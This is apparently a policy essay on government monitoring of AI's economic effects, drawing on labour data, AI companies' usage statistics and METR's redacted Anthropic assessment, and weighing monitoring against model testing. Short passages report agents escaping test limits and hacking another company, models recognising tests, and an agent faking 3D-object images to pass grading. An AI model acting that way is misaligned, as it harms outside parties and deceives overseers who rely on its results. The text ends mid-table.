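Existing proposals would not give statisticians all the data they need to compare AI use with headcount by occupation across employers. California will collect occupations and job functions, but only from employers that have already blamed AI for layoffs. New York's pending act would collect details of AI use from every covered business but would not require total headcount by occupation.

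Statistical estimates also could not replace layoff notices, because they would arrive too late to warn anyone. A claims handler who will lose her job in 90 days needs to know now, whether or not economists later attribute the layoff to AI.

### Cost and confidentiality

The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* opposes the pending act on behalf of more than 3,200 members. The council argues that businesses can't separate AI's effects from ordinary restructuring or changes in the economy, and that fines for failing to report estimates of those effects would punish businesses for not knowing something they can't know. The council is right about the estimates, as the insurer's 1,000 layoffs illustrate, but its argument is much weaker against reporting headcounts, which employers need to run a payroll.

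The council also fears that competitors could learn how a company uses AI. Under the act, the state would publish only combined figures by sector, location and business size, but a table for a rural county with one large hospital would describe that hospital. Statistical offices avoid this by withholding figures based on too few employers, and the state could do the same. It could also drop the questions about companies' objectives and data protection, which add little to an estimate of job losses.

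The cost to government looks modest. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951* (2026) estimated that an earlier, broader version of the bill would cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year afterwards. That excludes employers' costs, which would weigh most on small firms. New York's legislators lowered the act's threshold from 100 employees to 50 before passing it, so a business with 51 employees would file the same annual report as a large company. A sample survey would spare most small firms from reporting.

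## Company records of AI use and governments' access to them

Employers' reports on AI use depend on what managers know about how their staff use it. AI companies have direct records, because every request to a hosted chatbot passes through their computers. These records are available sooner and are more detailed than official adoption surveys, but each company has data only on its own customers and decides what to publish.

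### How Anthropic turns conversations into statistics

Anthropic has published several editions of its Economic Index since early 2025. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) explains how the first worked. For the main analysis, the researchers sampled a million conversations from free and Pro accounts in December 2024 and January 2025. They left out business customers, including companies that build Claude into their own software.

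A tool called Clio then had Claude match each conversation to a work task in O\*NET. Claude narrowed the choice in steps, much as it did in AISI's later study of public agent tools. For example, a request to fix a faulty program would count towards a task such as correcting errors in code.

To protect privacy, Handa and colleagues dropped every task that had fewer than 15 conversations or came from fewer than five accounts. If four museum curators had asked Claude 50 times about restoring tapestries, the task would not have appeared. The rule hardly affects the totals, since 15 conversations are 0.0015% of a million, but it reduces the number of tasks that appear to involve AI. In a sample of four million, a task could be a quarter as common and still meet the thresholds. A later report could therefore find AI in more kinds of work just because it used a larger sample.

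Finally, Claude sorted the conversations into automation and augmentation, the researchers' term for assistance. Automation includes handing Claude a whole task, such as formatting a document, and pasting in error messages until a program works. Augmentation includes improving a draft with Claude, learning about a subject and asking Claude to check finished work.

In these first results, 43% of conversations were classed as automation and 57% as assistance. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of use, followed by arts, design and media with 10.3%. About 36% of occupations showed some use of Claude in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% showed it in at least three-quarters. Physical therapy, for instance, showed use in research and patient education but not in hands-on treatment.

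The categories describe the request, not the person who made it, so a question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone trying to lose weight. Anthropic also can't see what happens after the conversation, so the 43% is not an estimate of job displacement. A user may rewrite a report that Claude seemed to produce alone, or an employer may use what a worker learned from Claude to eliminate a job.

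### What the index measured in 2026

The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's report, *Economic primitives*, added estimates of how complex each task was, how much Claude decided for itself and whether it succeeded. Claude makes these estimates too, so the reported success rate would be too high if Claude overrated its own work.

Earlier editions each sampled a single week, but for the June edition Anthropic (2026) sampled some conversations every day. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A labour ministry could use daily figures like these to see whether requests for help with job applications jump after a large factory closes, if enough people in the area use Claude.

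The June edition also classified what each conversation produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, compared with 37.2% for computer and mathematical work in the first edition. The lower share does not show that people were programming less with Claude, because the June edition classified conversations by output instead of occupation. Its figure also covers ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

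People delegate more in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. Half of the chat and Cowork conversations that produced a blog post or article took 13 or more rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A government that tracked only chats would miss much of the shift towards automation.

The boundary between automation and assistance may also have moved. One of the June edition's examples of automation is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Under the 2025 definitions, this exchange looks more like improving a draft together, which counted as assistance. Anyone comparing the two years would need to apply one set of definitions to both samples.

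Anthropic linked usage data to survey responses for the first time, covering about 9,700 people. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. People who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. But about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Their optimism is weak evidence of how call-centre agents whose employers chose the AI view their own prospects.

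Heavy use also doesn't show where AI matters most. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (November 2026) described a separate study of 207,049 Claude sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of them, but scientists in an accompanying survey ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

### OpenAI's and Microsoft's figures

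OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a September 2025 paper by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard. They analysed 1.5 million conversations when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Like Anthropic's first report, the study covered consumers.

The results were very different from Claude's. Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages dealt with computer programming, National Review reported. Writing was the most common use at work, at 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users wanted ChatGPT to change their own text. Users sought tutoring or teaching in about a tenth of all messages.

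Part of the gap between 37.2% and 4.2% comes from how the companies measured use. Anthropic's category covers all computer and mathematical work, Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted messages, and the samples came from different months. But these differences probably can't explain all of a ninefold gap, so Claude's customers in early 2025 must have been much more interested in programming than ChatGPT's.

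Microsoft focuses more on how many people use AI than on what they use it for. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the company starts with anonymous data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) reports that, by this measure, 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 31.3% in the United States and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates.

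The world has roughly 5.3 billion people of working age, so 17.8% of them is about 940 million. An earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, gave a figure of 1.2 billion, but that counted people who had ever used an AI tool. Microsoft's method allows quick comparisons of many countries, but people whose devices send data to Microsoft may use AI more or less than people with other devices. Adjusting for the number of devices does not correct for this difference.

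### Why one company's data can mislead

Suppose a company has 20% of all AI use, and 40% of its conversations are about coding. Its rivals have the other 80%, and only 10% of their conversations are about coding. The share across all companies is:

0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 10% = 8% + 8% = 16%

A government that relied on the first company's report would put coding at two and a half times its true share. This is selection bias, because the people in the data differ from the people the government wants to know about. Collecting ten times as many conversations would not correct the error, since it would only give a more precise estimate of coding's 40% share of that company's own conversations.

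Trends can mislead too. The table divides 1,000 conversations between the company and its rivals. Then people who don't use AI for coding switch to the company, taking 100 conversations with them.

| | Coding at the company | Coding at its rivals | Coding overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |
| After the switch | 80 of 300 (27%) | 80 of 700 (11%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

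The company would report a sharp fall in coding even though nobody had changed how they used AI. The Economic Index may have a similar problem. Anthropic notes that its early users were highly technical and that its newest users bring tasks from lower-paid occupations.

Statisticians could correct for this if every large company reported its total use and classified conversations the same way. They would still miss people who download an open model and run it on their own computers, because those conversations do not have to reach the developer.

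### Voluntary and compulsory routes to the data

Governments can wait for companies to publish, ask for more, or require disclosure by law. Britain signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Anthropic offered its Economic Index as evidence about AI and work in Britain, but the data behind it were already public. Model testing is the more visible result of Britain's relations with these companies. In UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), a minister said on 3 December that AISI continues to test the most capable models before release.

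At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading AI companies reportedly promised to share anonymous, aggregated findings about how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. A company could fulfil that promise by publishing a report like the Economic Index. The company would still choose the questions, categories and dates, and a government could not require a breakdown for, say, accountants in Leeds.

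Anthropic has gone somewhat further with academic researchers. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups independently analysed the combined results. The company acknowledged that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real use, and that their published analyses often answer the labs' questions instead of outsiders'. A government could ask for the same arrangement to get answers to its own questions without holding anyone's conversations, but the company could still refuse a study or end the programme.

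British statistical law offers more certainty. The Statistics of Trade Act 1947 lets the government compel businesses to answer surveys. Since 2017 the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the Office for National Statistics, has also had the power to require larger businesses to hand over records it needs for official statistics. It could use this power to get a supermarket's sales data instead of sending a questionnaire, or in principle to get monthly counts of British conversations by task from an AI company. AISI could not use this power itself, and an American company might dispute a demand for records that it keeps abroad.

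In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets regulators demand data from very large online platforms and search engines to check that they obey the Act. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to get internal data to study certain risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public.

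Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has designated, and the threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. But designating a chatbot as a search engine might not give researchers access to its other conversations, such as those in which people seek comfort or draft a contract. Article 40 is also meant for studying particular risks, so a researcher who wanted a regular count of AI use at work might not qualify.

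In a September 2026 letter, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the British AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, 2026). She was concerned about OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company. A new law that responds to such incidents might still not cover data on ordinary AI use.

### A plan to connect the records

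Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, proposed that governments lead efforts to combine information about AI systems after their release. They observed that civil society did most of the monitoring of released systems with limited capacity, and that AI companies had little incentive to share their data. They suggested specific data for governments to request, based on what had worked in other industries.

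The plan combines information about the models that businesses build into their products, how people use those products, and the incidents and wider effects that follow. In the call-centre example, an AI company would report how many call centres had connected its model to their systems, and the call centres would report what share of calls the model handled without human help. Officials would compare both reports with payrolls and customer complaints. This could show whether jobs disappear mainly where the model works alone or also where it drafts replies for human agents.

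Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop also want each piece of information to inform a particular response. If staff numbers fall only where the model works alone, for example, a government could direct its retraining money to those workplaces. This is a useful test of a data request, because officials who can't name a decision the data would change probably don't need it.

The main difficulty is matching records from different organisations. An AI company may identify a customer only by the account that pays for computing, while payroll records list a legal employer, and that employer may use the AI through another firm's software. Matching the records requires common identifiers and permission to use them. Combined records also reveal more about people and businesses than separate ones do, which makes the data more valuable but a leak more harmful.

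### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

A company can admit outside investigators and still control what the public learns. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. The study examined AI in one workplace in more detail than any adoption survey could.

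METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

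METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly. This matters because much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it.

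Voluntary access still had some value. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the company's August report and other internal data to challenge the report publicly. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Redactions had mattered less in an exercise earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that, with a few stated exceptions, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

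In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) said the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and said the company continued to assess this trade-off.

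Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason to keep material from the public was not necessarily a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's reason has some merit. If the evidence described a faster way to build powerful models, publishing it could help less careful developers as well as cost the company money. Confidential disclosure would reduce that risk, though each additional reader makes a leak more likely. The company with the most to lose from disclosure currently decides which risk matters more, but a law could give that decision to a court or an independent official.

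### Privacy, trade secrets and compulsion

People's conversations with AI can include details of their medical symptoms, debts, immigration problems and political opinions. Even a government that collected these conversations only for statistics would create another copy for hackers to steal, and a later government might search it for other purposes. Some people would stop asking about an illness or a debt if they thought officials could read the conversation, which would harm them and make the statistics less accurate.

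The same objection is much weaker against counts. A law could require companies to classify conversations on their own computers and send the government only totals, after removing small groups as the Economic Index does. The government would then learn less about rare problems. If only four people in a region became severely dependent on a chatbot, they would not appear in the data, so interviews and health records would still be necessary.

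Officials would also have to check the classification, because small error rates can greatly inflate the reported share of a rare category. If 1% of conversations are about emotional support, and a classifier recognises all of them but wrongly adds 2% of the others, the reported share would be 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 3%, three times the true figure. Officials could test for this by giving the company several thousand invented conversations that experts had already labelled. They would not have to read any real conversations, but they would need staff able to design the test and understand the errors.

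Detailed usage data could also reveal trade secrets. It could show an AI company's rivals which of its products are gaining customers and in which industries. It could also expose the customers' own secrets, such as a drug company's questions about a new compound. Publishing only combined figures, as New York's pending act would, gives less protection when there are just a few large AI companies. If only two companies served hospitals, each could subtract its own number from the published total to learn the other's.

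A company required to hand over whatever records it held would have a reason to delete more of them or to record less in the first place. Requiring it to report a fixed set of counts every quarter, as companies already do with their accounts, would avoid that incentive.

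## Monitoring compared with model testing if alignment is easy

Governments can track AI's spread and effects with seven kinds of measurement, which differ most in how quickly they produce results and how well they show whether AI caused an effect.

| Measurement | What it covers | Delay | Can it show that AI is the cause? | Who holds the data | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of public agent tools | What developers let AI agents do | Weeks | No | Public code sites | Which industries regulators should examine |
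| Persuasion experiments | Changes in political opinion | Months | Yes, for the conversations tested | Researchers | Election rules and public warnings |
| Studies of dependence and skill | Attachment, loneliness, performance without AI | Months or years | Yes in randomised trials, otherwise weakly | Researchers and hospitals | Rules for chatbots, professional training |
| Business surveys | Share of firms that use AI | Weeks | No | Statistical offices | Support for firms that adopt slowly |
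| Payroll and tax records | Jobs, hours and pay | Months to two years | Partly | Payroll companies and the state | Retraining and benefits |
| Employers' layoff reports | Layoffs that employers attribute to AI | Often none, since notices precede layoffs | No, they record the employer's opinion | Labour departments | Help for the workers affected |
| AI companies' usage records | What people ask AI to do | Days for the company, months for the public | No | AI companies | Which occupations and risks to study |

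All seven would be just as necessary if alignment were easy. Results that arrive quickly tend to provide weak evidence about cause. Experiments provide stronger evidence, but each one takes months and covers a few models, which companies may have replaced by the time results appear.

Officials can partly offset the sources' weaknesses by using them in sequence. Suppose usage records show in January that requests about insurance claims have doubled. A business survey could show by March whether insurers account for the rise, and payrolls could show by autumn whether they have stopped hiring trainees. The government could then offer retraining to a randomly chosen half of the trainees who applied for it and find out a year later whether it helped.

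*The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) describes a workshop in Brussels in June 2026 where economists, civil servants and civil society groups prioritised four indicators: junior job vacancies, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in firm structure caused by AI, and the labour share of GDP (the part of national income that goes to workers). Participants warned that these indicators vary greatly in reliability and in how firmly anyone can attribute a change to AI. The labour share, for instance, could fall because energy companies had a profitable year.

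### Harms that no single conversation contains

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 100 firms are hiring. Each person sends ten applications, so the average firm receives 100. Then an AI model lets each person write 100 good applications in the same time, and the average firm receives 1,000, although there are no more jobs than before. Firms can't read that many applications, so they use software to reject most applicants or hire people they already know. A tester examining the model would find that it wrote honest, persuasive applications. The harm would appear only in figures such as applications per vacancy or the time people spend out of work.

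The main argument for monitoring if alignment is easy is that many diffusion harms come from large numbers of people each doing something reasonable. Bernardi and colleagues make the related point that AI's part in a harm is often indirect, diffuse and unpredictable, much more so than smoking's part in disease. They recommend a repeating cycle in which society assesses the risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they work. Model tests can help assess the risks, but a government that limited each jobseeker to 30 applications a month would have to collect data on jobseekers and firms to find out whether the limit helped.

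Tests also give little idea of when an effect will arrive. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the models. If they are right, two countries could buy the same model in the same month and see its effects on employment years apart. They call resilience, society's capacity to adapt, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The three are founding a non-profit, STABL, which plans to measure particular benefits and harms of AI and study disruption in labour markets. A non-profit can do much of this work, but it can't compel employers to share payroll records.

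#### A larger version of the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that many small steps of this kind could end in catastrophe, as people lose influence over the systems society depends on. Current trends and incentives might be enough to cause this, even if no AI system is hostile and no single breakthrough occurs.

Taxation shows how this could happen. A state that gets most of its revenue from wages has a strong reason to keep its people healthy, educated and in work. If employers each replaced most of their workers with AI simply because it was cheaper, the state could get most of its revenue from the few companies that owned the AI. Citizens could still vote, but the state would no longer need their labour, and strikes would lose much of their force.

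Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar path for decision-making. If AI appears to make better decisions than people, competition pushes companies, ministries and armies to rely on it more. Its work may then become so hard for people to check that they need other AI systems to audit it, which makes them rely on AI even more.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic path that, at its extreme, ends with people losing their jobs and being unable to afford basic necessities. No single agent or event causes this, so society would have to manage much of the risk downstream, through how it adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

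These arguments are speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also need a reason why voters and governments would not intervene during a decades-long decline. One possible reason is that nobody measures it. Kulveit and colleagues call for more data collection, along with regulation and international coordination. The labour share of GDP would be a crude indicator. If it fell from 60% to 40% over 15 years while AI use rose, these scenarios would be worth taking more seriously, and if it stayed at 60%, less so.

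### Who has a reason to measure

Developers have a strong commercial reason to make their models obedient. An accountant, for example, will not keep paying for an assistant that invents receipts. If ordinary training is enough to prevent this, companies will do most of the necessary work themselves and test their products before selling them. But an accountant has no reason to pay more for a model whose developer counts the trainees that accountancy firms no longer hire. The people harmed are the trainees, who aren't the developer's customers.

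The state therefore adds more by measuring social costs than by repeating tests that a developer would run anyway. Goodger and Wierzbicka point out that only AI providers can gather comprehensive data on real use, and they think these companies benefit more from people believing that AI at work is inevitable than from transparency. The companies also hire leading economists and publish forecasts and policy proposals. Goodger and Wierzbicka want researchers to have a legal right to the data.

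Despite the incentive against measurement, Anthropic and OpenAI publish analyses of how people use their models. Good data can help a company find customers, and a reputation for openness may help it avoid harsher laws. But neither motive gives a company much reason to find out whether its product has made people lonelier.

Developers don't bear all the costs of misuse either. If a criminal uses a model to empty a pensioner's bank account, most of the loss falls on the pensioner or the bank. The developer may therefore spend too little on preventing misuse, which is a reason for the state to keep testing models even if alignment is easy.

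### Obedient models and malicious users

Some users of an aligned model intend harm. The developer can train the model to refuse them, but has to decide which requests are risky enough to refuse. Bernardi and colleagues give the example that removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a terrorist, but would also hinder students and scientists working on vaccines. Tests can help the developer decide by comparing how much a safeguard hinders the terrorist with how much it hinders the scientists.

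Governments have some advantages in this kind of testing. A developer's staff may not know which piece of information would solve the hardest problem in making a weapon, and a government that does know can't safely tell every AI company. But it can have its own cleared staff question the model and report only whether the answers were dangerous.

Safeguards on one company's product do not cover other models. People with a copy of a model can cheaply remove some of its safeguards, and the cost of training a model of a given quality keeps falling. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

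Falling costs make early tests more useful. If a test shows that the best model can find flaws in a water company's software, cheaper and less protected models will probably be able to do so later, and the company has until then to repair it. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which paid for work to strengthen infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread. Statistics on cyberattacks would have shown the problem only after the attacks had begun.

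### Evidence that alignment is easy

Testing is one of the few ways to find out whether alignment is easy, so a government can't assume that it is when deciding how much testing it needs. Good behaviour by ordinary products is only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because rare failures may escape notice.

Even a large test leaves considerable doubt about how often an agent will fail. If a tester gives an agent 3,000 varied tasks and sees no serious failures, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%. But if people gave such agents 10 million similar tasks a day, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 10,000 serious failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in use as it did in the test, although models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

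Monitoring can also help, because reports of incidents from real use would reveal rare failures that no affordable test could find. Bernardi and colleagues recommend both evaluations before release and a reporting system afterwards. But a report comes only after a failure, and a government would want to know before then if a very capable model was beyond its developer's control.

The incidents of 2026 count against assuming that alignment is easy. OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company, and other developers' agents also entered outside systems. Nobody intended the agents to do this. Mistakes in setting up some of the tests were partly to blame, and ordinary training might yet prevent such behaviour. But a government that had already closed its testing team because it believed alignment was easy would have had to rely on the developers to explain what happened.

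### The Remote Labor Index

Tests can also give early warning of economic effects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made from real freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, developed it together. An AI agent receives a client's instructions and files and must produce finished work. People then compare the result with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

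新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese account of the index, describes its 240 projects. They came from 358 freelancers on Upwork and covered 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each.

In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. The record then rose to 4.17%, and by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Across 240 projects, that is a rise from 6 completed to about 99 in 13 months.

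Statistics gave officials no comparable sign that agents would soon be able to do two-fifths of the freelance projects in the index. The share of US businesses using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, rose by about eight percentage points over much the same period, and few firms reported cutting jobs because of AI.

Some of the improvement came from spending more and organising the work differently. In the July evaluation, a second agent inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Claude Fable 5 could use up to $150 of computing on a project, against $50 for the other models. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation, but its score would have been 14.6% even if it had failed the rest. These differences make the index a poor measure of progress in the models alone, but they matter less to a labour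 ministry, which wants to know what an employer can buy.

#### From a test score to a lost contract

The price may matter as much as the score. At a score of 16.1%, a client who spent the full $150 on every attempt would pay about $930 for each acceptable project (150 ÷ 0.161), more than the average freelance project's value of $600. At 41.3%, with the same limit, the cost would be about $360. A higher score can therefore make AI cheaper than a freelancer, and clients might switch quite suddenly. The real comparison is less favourable to AI, because somebody has to check which results are acceptable, and the projects AI completes may be the cheaper ones.

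Checking the projects is difficult. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried using AI to grade them, the graders overstated one model's success almost threefold. One model had submitted faked pictures of a 3D object, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the object. A ministry that relied on automatic grading could badly overestimate the threat to jobs.

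Freelance projects also come with complete instructions, unlike most jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Kapoor and colleagues likewise see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

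A tool can also perform much worse in use than in tests. The sepsis tool described in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

The index is therefore a good reason to start monitoring freelancers' earnings, but it does not reliably predict how far they will fall. An official who acted on the 2.5% score in October 2025 could have begun collecting monthly data on the earnings of animators and web developers before agents could do much of their work. The official could now compare earnings from before and after agents improved.

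### When evidence changes no decision

Monitoring does little good if nobody acts on the findings. The rise of Chinese imports in the United States is a discouraging precedent. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American areas whose factories faced different levels of Chinese competition between 1990 and 2007. To separate the effects of that competition from those of changes in American demand, they used the growth of China's exports to other rich countries.

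They found that the more exposed areas had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force. Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment over the period. The paper appeared almost 12 years after China joined the World Trade Organization, by which time many of the factories had closed.

Someone who favours monitoring can argue that earlier evidence would have helped. Officials had records of imports and local employment throughout those years, and a team assigned to compare them might have found the pattern while people still had jobs to protect. But what happened after 2013 supports the objection. The United States had a programme, created in 1962, to retrain workers who lost their jobs to imports. In 2022, after politicians had known about the damage for years, Congress let the programme's authorisation lapse and it stopped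 accepting new workers.

Bernardi and colleagues draw a similar warning from smoking, where governments took decades to act on well-understood harms. They add that acting late could be especially harmful with AI, because mass job losses could cause unrest and instability that would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

A government could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what it will do when a figure crosses a set level. American states already pay unemployment benefits for longer when unemployment is high enough. Similarly, a law could open a training fund when hiring of people under 25 falls by more than 10% in a group of occupations and stays that low for six months. Nobody would first have to prove that AI was the cause. An ordinary recession would sometimes trigger the fund, which seems an acceptable mistake, since those workers would need help too. The rule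 would also make the statistics more politically sensitive, and President Trump has already dismissed a head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

#### Who needs help

Another version of the objection is that governments already know enough to act. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that governments should help workers now, even though the pace and size of job losses are uncertain. Some help, such as better unemployment insurance, would be useful however AI affects jobs, so governments need not wait for another survey before providing it.

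Evidence matters more when a government can't afford to help everyone. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) expects AI to affect workers unevenly, so it favours targeted policies that can change. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (January 2026), from the AI policy research centre GovAI, shows what targeting might save. It combines AI exposure scores for 356 occupations with an index of how well workers could manage changing jobs.

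Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations where workers had a better than average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million were in occupations with high exposure and low capacity to adapt, mostly clerical and administrative. If retraining cost $5,000 a person, offering it to all 37.1 million would cost about $186 billion, and offering it only to the 6.1 million would cost about $31 billion.

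Targeting by exposure alone could still send the money to the wrong people. Payroll records could show which clerical occupations were actually shrinking. They could also help the government decide when to use different tools. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for workers into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Slowing adoption, for instance, makes more sense if jobs are disappearing faster than people can retrain, whereas income support can help even when the losses are gradual.

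### Statistical offices or AI institutes

Even if monitoring is worth paying for, a government may not need to employ AI specialists to do it. Statisticians already run business surveys, and labour economists know how to use payroll records. Goodger and Wierzbicka propose putting a new European monitoring body in the European Commission's employment directorate, where it would work with the AI Office without being part of it.

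Britain has also separated monitoring from model testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) announced a new body in June, run jointly by the Treasury and the technology department and chaired by the economist Simon Johnson. The institute took over the Future of Work Unit. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share information about how they use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a statement promising to collaborate and share insights about AI use in the British economy, but the statement does not list any data they must provide.

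In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) plans to produce regular dashboards for the whole government on AI adoption and economic effects, and wants to link public records with private ones. It will support the Office for National Statistics on measurement methods and develop economic scenarios with other bodies, including the AI Security Institute. Its role in policy is only advisory.

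Britain's decision supports much of the objection. A government that wants to know how many firms use AI, or whether trainee accountants are losing work, mainly needs economists and good access to data. It would make little sense to move the labour force survey to a laboratory that tests whether models can help people make bioweapons.

Other parts of monitoring need people who understand AI systems. These people have to check AI companies' classifiers, build chatbots for persuasion experiments, and recognise when a new kind of agent makes last year's survey question obsolete. Much of this work uses the same skills as model testing. For example, an engineer who can tell whether an agent really completed a project could help both a testing team and a labour ministry.

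If alignment is easy, a government still has reason to keep some AI specialists, but probably fewer than it would need for a large testing programme. A dozen engineers who spent part of their time with statisticians might be enough to check company data and design better questions. The AI Economics Institute follows the AI Security Institute's model of bringing outside specialists into government, so it could employ some of these engineers, though it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

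### Where the next pound should go

Suppose a government has spent equally on monitoring and testing and has one more pound to spend. The table gives invented values for the good the pound would do.

| | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 3 | 1 |
| Testing | 2 | 10 |

If alignment is easy, monitoring does more good than testing because most of the remaining harm comes from ordinary use. Testing still has some value because people can misuse models. If alignment is hard, testing might help prevent a catastrophe, which matters far more than better data on jobs.

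The government doesn't know which case is real. If p is the probability that alignment is easy, the expected value of each choice is:

monitoring = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

testing = 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p

At p = 0.5, monitoring is worth 2 and testing is worth 6. Both are worth 2.8 at p = 0.9. At p = 0.95, monitoring is worth 2.9 and testing is worth 2.4.

If a minister asks why the state would need technical staff if alignment were easy, the first reason given should therefore be monitoring. But the next pound should go to testing unless the government is more than 90% confident that alignment is easy. A government that is 80% confident, for example, could still reasonably prefer testing.

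The 90% depends on the invented values. In general, the probability at which monitoring overtakes testing is:

threshold = testing's lead if alignment is hard ÷ (that lead + monitoring's lead if alignment is easy)

With the original values, this is 9 ÷ (9 + 1).

| Change to the values | Threshold |
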